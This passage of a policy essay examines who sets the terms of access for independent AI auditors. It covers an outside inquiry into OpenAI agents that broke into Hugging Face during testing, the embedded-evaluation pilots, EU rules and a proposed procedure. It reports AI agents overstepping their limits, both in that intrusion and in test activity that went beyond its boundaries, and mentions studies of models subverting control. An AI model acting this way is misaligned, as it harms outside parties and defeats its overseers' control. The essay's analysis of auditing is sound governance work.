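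An auditor using these tests can wrongly accuse an honest developer, because a new system prompt or sampling setting might also change how often the model outputs 7. *CertClaim* (2026) notes that current methods compare a service with the claimed model in only one configuration, so a legitimate change can look like a substitution. These methods can also miss a modified version of the claimed model, because it still resembles the original more than any other model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) finds that tests based only on outputs are often unreliable against realistic substitutions, and that many stronger methods need access that outsiders don't have. Adding noise to log-probabilities would make small differences between models even harder to detect.

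An auditor of a closed model usually has no genuine copy to compare it with. The auditor can instead send the same questions to the audited model and the public service. If the answers differ, the auditor knows that something has changed, but not whether it was the weights, a filter or a setting. Brundage and colleagues include statistical checks of this kind in their second level of assurance.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version of a model an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. Identifiers let auditors compare two audits, but auditors still have to trust the developer to apply them honestly. Cryptography could eventually remove the need for that trust. The developer would calculate a digital fingerprint from the weights, and the fingerprint would change if any weight changed. Secure hardware would then confirm that the audited model and the public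 service both had that fingerprint. The fingerprint would also have to cover the system prompt, the filters and the tools the model can use, because the same weights can behave safely in one product and dangerously in another.

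## Who should set the terms of access for AI auditors?

AI developers set most of the terms today, either alone or in contracts with auditors who have little bargaining power. EU regulators can demand access for some purposes, and Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. The census dispute suggests that a legislature should set the goal of an audit, auditors should choose the method, and an independent body should settle disputes over access.

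### The 2026 inquiry at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Goyal and colleagues note that the break-in did not trigger California's reporting law, which covers only narrowly defined "critical safety incidents". OpenAI chose to invite outside investigators and agreed the terms with them. The investigators describe those terms in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

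The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had six days on site and seven questions. Six of the questions closely resembled ones that METR had already published as a guide for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement left out three other topics in METR's guide:

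- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour

The inquiry's scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of the company's own investigation, so the inquiry could explain what the agents had done but not assess how well the company had guarded against it.

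The investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and first gave them about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. It invited them back twice. After they reported that the data were incomplete, it supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts. Nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions in some depth. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the material. The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also off limits to its own researchers.

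OpenAI could redact the investigators' report, but not the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state on the first page that, except where the report notes otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

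That statement is valuable because it comes from people who saw the material before OpenAI removed it. But readers have to trust the investigators, who acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators who depend on a company's invitation have a reason to soften their criticism of it.

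The terms were better than those of an earlier review, in which METR (2025) examined OpenAI's safety tests for an open-weight model. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval for its public post, and OpenAI's guidelines defined which recommendations were in scope.

### Three dismissals

In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said it fired them for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

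Korbak reported being told that the dismissal was over how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that "talking to METR" was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The researchers also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety.

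The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, and a company can have good reasons to keep that private. The uncertainty is a problem for auditors either way. METR's team relied on conversations with staff to understand how OpenAI had assembled the datasets, and employees will say less if they can't tell which conversations could get them fired. A written rule on what staff may tell an auditor would protect both the employees and the company's secrets.

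### Terms set by contract

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Anthropic had already made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internals of models).

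The table compares the summer inquiry with two of the pilots. The terms come from METR, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and an Apollo statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | Summer inquiry | Transluce pilot | Apollo Research pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Six days | Six weeks | Four months |
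| Subject | Seven questions about one incident | OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone could detect it |
| What OpenAI may redact | Any non-public information except the scope and terms | On request, trade secrets and other non-public information | On request, confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
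| What the auditor may say about the limits | Whether redactions removed anything important | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how its restrictions affected the conclusions | How redactions and other limits affected the conclusions |

These are real improvements. If OpenAI refuses a request from Transluce, the public will hear about it. Transluce can also take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives, and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete report.

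But OpenAI still decides each request for more access, and Transluce can send only people OpenAI approves. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it isn't allowed to publish results about such models. Even its most worrying finding would reach the board committee but not the public if it concerned one of them.

Apollo may not publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's team must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them but is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two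 of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Mowshowitz judges the whole programme similarly, but welcomes OpenAI's decision to do it voluntarily. He also thinks Goodfire's project looks more like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

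The most promising idea is in METR's terms, under which the developer knows what it is exposing and the auditor decides how to examine it. According to the part of OpenAI's announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, the company picks the subject, its largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). Within that run and the agreed access, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own searches and experiments.

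A contract can cover details that no law would anticipate, and the parties can write one in weeks. But the developer loses little by walking away, because it can look for a less demanding auditor, while an auditor who refuses poor terms loses the audit. Common minimum terms would help. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' working conditions, and Transluce will use it to document its own conditions.

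### The developers' case for control

A developer that must answer for its model has a serious security argument for controlling where and how outsiders run it. Evaluators sometimes test models with lowered safeguards to see what the models can do. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the boundaries of the test.

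Audits also take staff time, often at a bad moment. OpenAI's researchers were still investigating the July incident when they had to collect data and answer questions for METR's team. Anthropic's pilot on user conversations had the same problem. OpenAI also limited quotations from the agents' raw reasoning because it may reveal secrets about how a company trains its models.

These are good reasons for a developer to control the room, the equipment and the copying of files, but they don't justify letting it choose the questions. Outside testers can lose control of a model, but the July incident began in OpenAI's own tests, so keeping the work in-house doesn't guarantee safety. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to attack their systems. A developer could also limit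 the burden on staff by agreeing on a number of hours in advance, without ruling out any topic.

Developers can let outsiders choose their own methods when they want to. OpenAI describes its pre-release testing as open-ended work in which outside teams do this. It has also tried to shape the wider field. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including one that would give companies time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. A short delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but delaying a finding about poor management mainly gives the company time to prepare its response.

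Neither the developer nor the auditor should have the final say on access, because each has a reason to ignore costs that fall on others. Suppose a deeper test would cost a developer $2 million in staff time and security, and has a one-in-ten chance of finding a fault that would otherwise cost the developer $5 million and everyone else $50 million. On average, the test saves $5.5 million, so it is worth doing. But the developer's share of that saving is only $500,000, so a developer that counts only its own money will refuse. An auditor who pays none of the costs has the opposite bias, and would want the test even if it cost the developer $20 million.

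### Regulators in the European Union

The EU has two models of a regulator that decides on access, one for AI models and one for online platforms.

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when the documents a company has supplied are not enough to judge whether the company complies, or when it wants to investigate a serious risk at EU level. The Commission may request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Its enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

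Article 92 of the AI Act is much stronger than the EU's voluntary code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. A developer and an evaluator can both accept that word and mean different things by it. But only the Commission can use the Article 92 powers. An evaluator who thinks a developer has shown too little can complain to the Commission, but cannot use the Act to get access. The system depends on the Commission having enough skilled staff and being willing to confront large companies.

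Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a bigger role by letting them apply for non-public data from very large platforms and search engines. They apply to a national regulator, normally in the country where the company has its EU base. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, show that the data are necessary, and be able to keep them secure. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to public health or elections. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request.

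The company then has fifteen days to ask for changes. It can do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. It must propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator has fifteen days to decide. The detailed rules for this procedure came into force in October 2025.

Article 40 is useful to AI auditors as a model because someone other than the company judges the company's objection, so the company can't refuse access simply by citing trade secrecy. The procedure also has weaknesses. Many large platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator has to handle a large share of the applications. Article 40 lets companies object but has no matching procedure for a researcher whose application fails. It was also written for platform data, so it offers no general right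 to study the internals of an AI model.

### Legislatures

A legislature can require audits, so that developers can't avoid difficult questions by not inviting auditors. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will be the first in any US state to do this for large frontier developers. They will need an independent audit every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a briefing from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

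Compulsory audits would remove the worry that METR's investigators described, because developers could no longer respond to a harsh report by refusing to invite other auditors. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies do with accountants, an auditor who wants to be rehired may accept narrow access.

Legislatures are also slow and AI changes quickly, so a law that listed the files and tools an auditor must receive would soon be out of date. A law that required only "sufficient" access would leave the auditor and the developer to argue over what counts as sufficient, as the EU's code does. Much can also depend on a law's definitions. California's reporting law did not cover the Hugging Face incident, partly because it deals with what models do outside of evaluations.

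### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body to oversee the private auditors they propose, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the accountants who audit companies listed in the United States. The new body would write standards, which the government would have final authority to approve, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. Standard terms would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. Developers could correct factual errors in a draft report but not influence its conclusions, and their boards would get the full report even if the public got a redacted one.

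This is the most detailed plan for keeping auditors honest. It does less to make developers cooperate, because the body's main sanction, loss of accreditation, falls on auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest indirect pressure, such as insurers and government contracts that require an audit. That could work on companies that want those contracts, but it's unlikely to get auditors access to a model that a developer keeps for internal use.

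The people who wrote the plan also have an interest in it. Several work for organisations that carry out evaluations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI, leads AVERI, an institute launched in January 2026 to promote such audits. Experience inside a developer is valuable in this work, but it also makes the plan's waiting periods necessary.

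| Who decides | Can they force a developer to open up? | Who can use the process? | Where can a refused auditor turn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | No | Anyone it invites | Nowhere outside the company |
| Contract | Only as far as the developer has agreed | The auditors who signed | Under Transluce's terms, executives and a board committee |
| European Commission | Yes, with fines | The Commission and experts it appoints | The Commission itself enforces the request |
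| National regulator under the Digital Services Act | Yes, for platform data | Researchers it approves | No special procedure |
| Legislature | Yes | Whoever the law names | A regulator or court, if the law provides for one |
| Independent body, as proposed | Only with a law or customers behind it | Accredited auditors | The body could hear appeals if it had that power |

### What the census record says about each

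In the census dispute, the Census Bureau chose the privacy budget, and the resulting errors affected villages and small ethnic groups. Unlike the Bureau, AI developers have a stake in the results, so there is a stronger case against letting them set the terms of access. But the Bureau more than tripled the privacy budget, weakening privacy protection, when the only people pressing for change were those who wanted information. If only auditors and developers negotiate access to chat records, nobody will represent the people who wrote them.

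The Bureau's trial files were the most useful part of its consultation, because users couldn't say what was wrong with the new method until they saw its results for their own areas. METR's investigators also couldn't tell what was missing from OpenAI's data until they had worked with it. Any contract or statute that fixes an auditor's access on the first day will miss such problems.

Courts did very little to set the terms of access to census data, since none ruled on how much noise was lawful. AI auditors would do even worse if a lawsuit were their only remedy. The OpenAI inquiry took eighteen days from the first day on site to the last, and a court would probably not have scheduled even a hearing in that time.

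The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 banned a technique without setting a goal. A regulator or legislature could make the same mistake by requiring white-box access in every audit, even though fairness audits gain more from extra queries. The EU's code is too vague, since "appropriate" specifies neither a technique nor a goal.

### A procedure the evidence suggests

The following proposal is an inference from the census record and the audits described above. No government has tried all of it, though most of its parts exist somewhere.

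A legislature, or a regulator acting under its law, would set the goal by deciding which questions an audit must be able to answer and how reliably, but would not list the tools. For example, the goal might be that auditors can find at least half of the hidden faults of a certain kind. An independent body could check whether a developer's terms meet the goal by planting known faults in test models and having auditors search for them under those terms. Among the 56 models with hidden habits, the best tool raised the AI agent's success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. If auditors searched for 40 independent faults under each set of terms, a gap that large would be about twice its standard error. With 100 faults, it would be more than three times its standard error, so a test of reasonable size could show whether a restriction matters. The regulator should also have to publish any proposed change to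 the goal and take comments on it before the change takes effect, which the Department did not do in 2026.

The auditor would choose the tests and ask for the access they require, and could make new requests as the work went on. The developer would control the security of the site. It could offer an alternative to any request, as platforms can under the Digital Services Act, but would have to show that the alternative answers the same question. For instance, if an auditor asks for activations, the developer might offer to run the auditor's program on them and return the scores. Requests for user records would also need approval from a data protection authority, which would represent the users. Serious incidents would start an audit automatically. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent researchers to investigate such incidents, or at least review the company's investigation.

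**Publication.** The auditor would publish the questions, terms and funding source before starting work. The final report would list every refused request. The developer could remove material to protect personal privacy, to avoid helping attackers, or to keep a genuine trade secret, and the report would mark each removal and give the reason. Embarrassment would not be a valid reason. The regulator and the company's board would receive the full text, including findings about models that the company uses only internally. The public would get at least the conclusion about those models. The developer could delay publication for a fixed period to repair an exploitable flaw, but not to answer criticism.

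An auditor who was refused access could appeal to a panel outside the company, whose members would have the technical skill and security clearance to inspect the disputed material on site. Allowing each side fifteen days, as the Digital Services Act does, would suit a yearly audit but would have taken up the entire OpenAI inquiry. After an incident, the panel would need to decide within two or three days. Employees could also ask the panel in advance whether they may discuss a subject with an auditor, and could cite its answer if the company later objected. Either side could still go to court, but the panel's decision would apply in the meantime unless a judge suspended it because the access couldn't be undone. If the developer still refused, the auditor would have to report that the question remained unanswered, and the developer would not pass the audit if the law required an answer.
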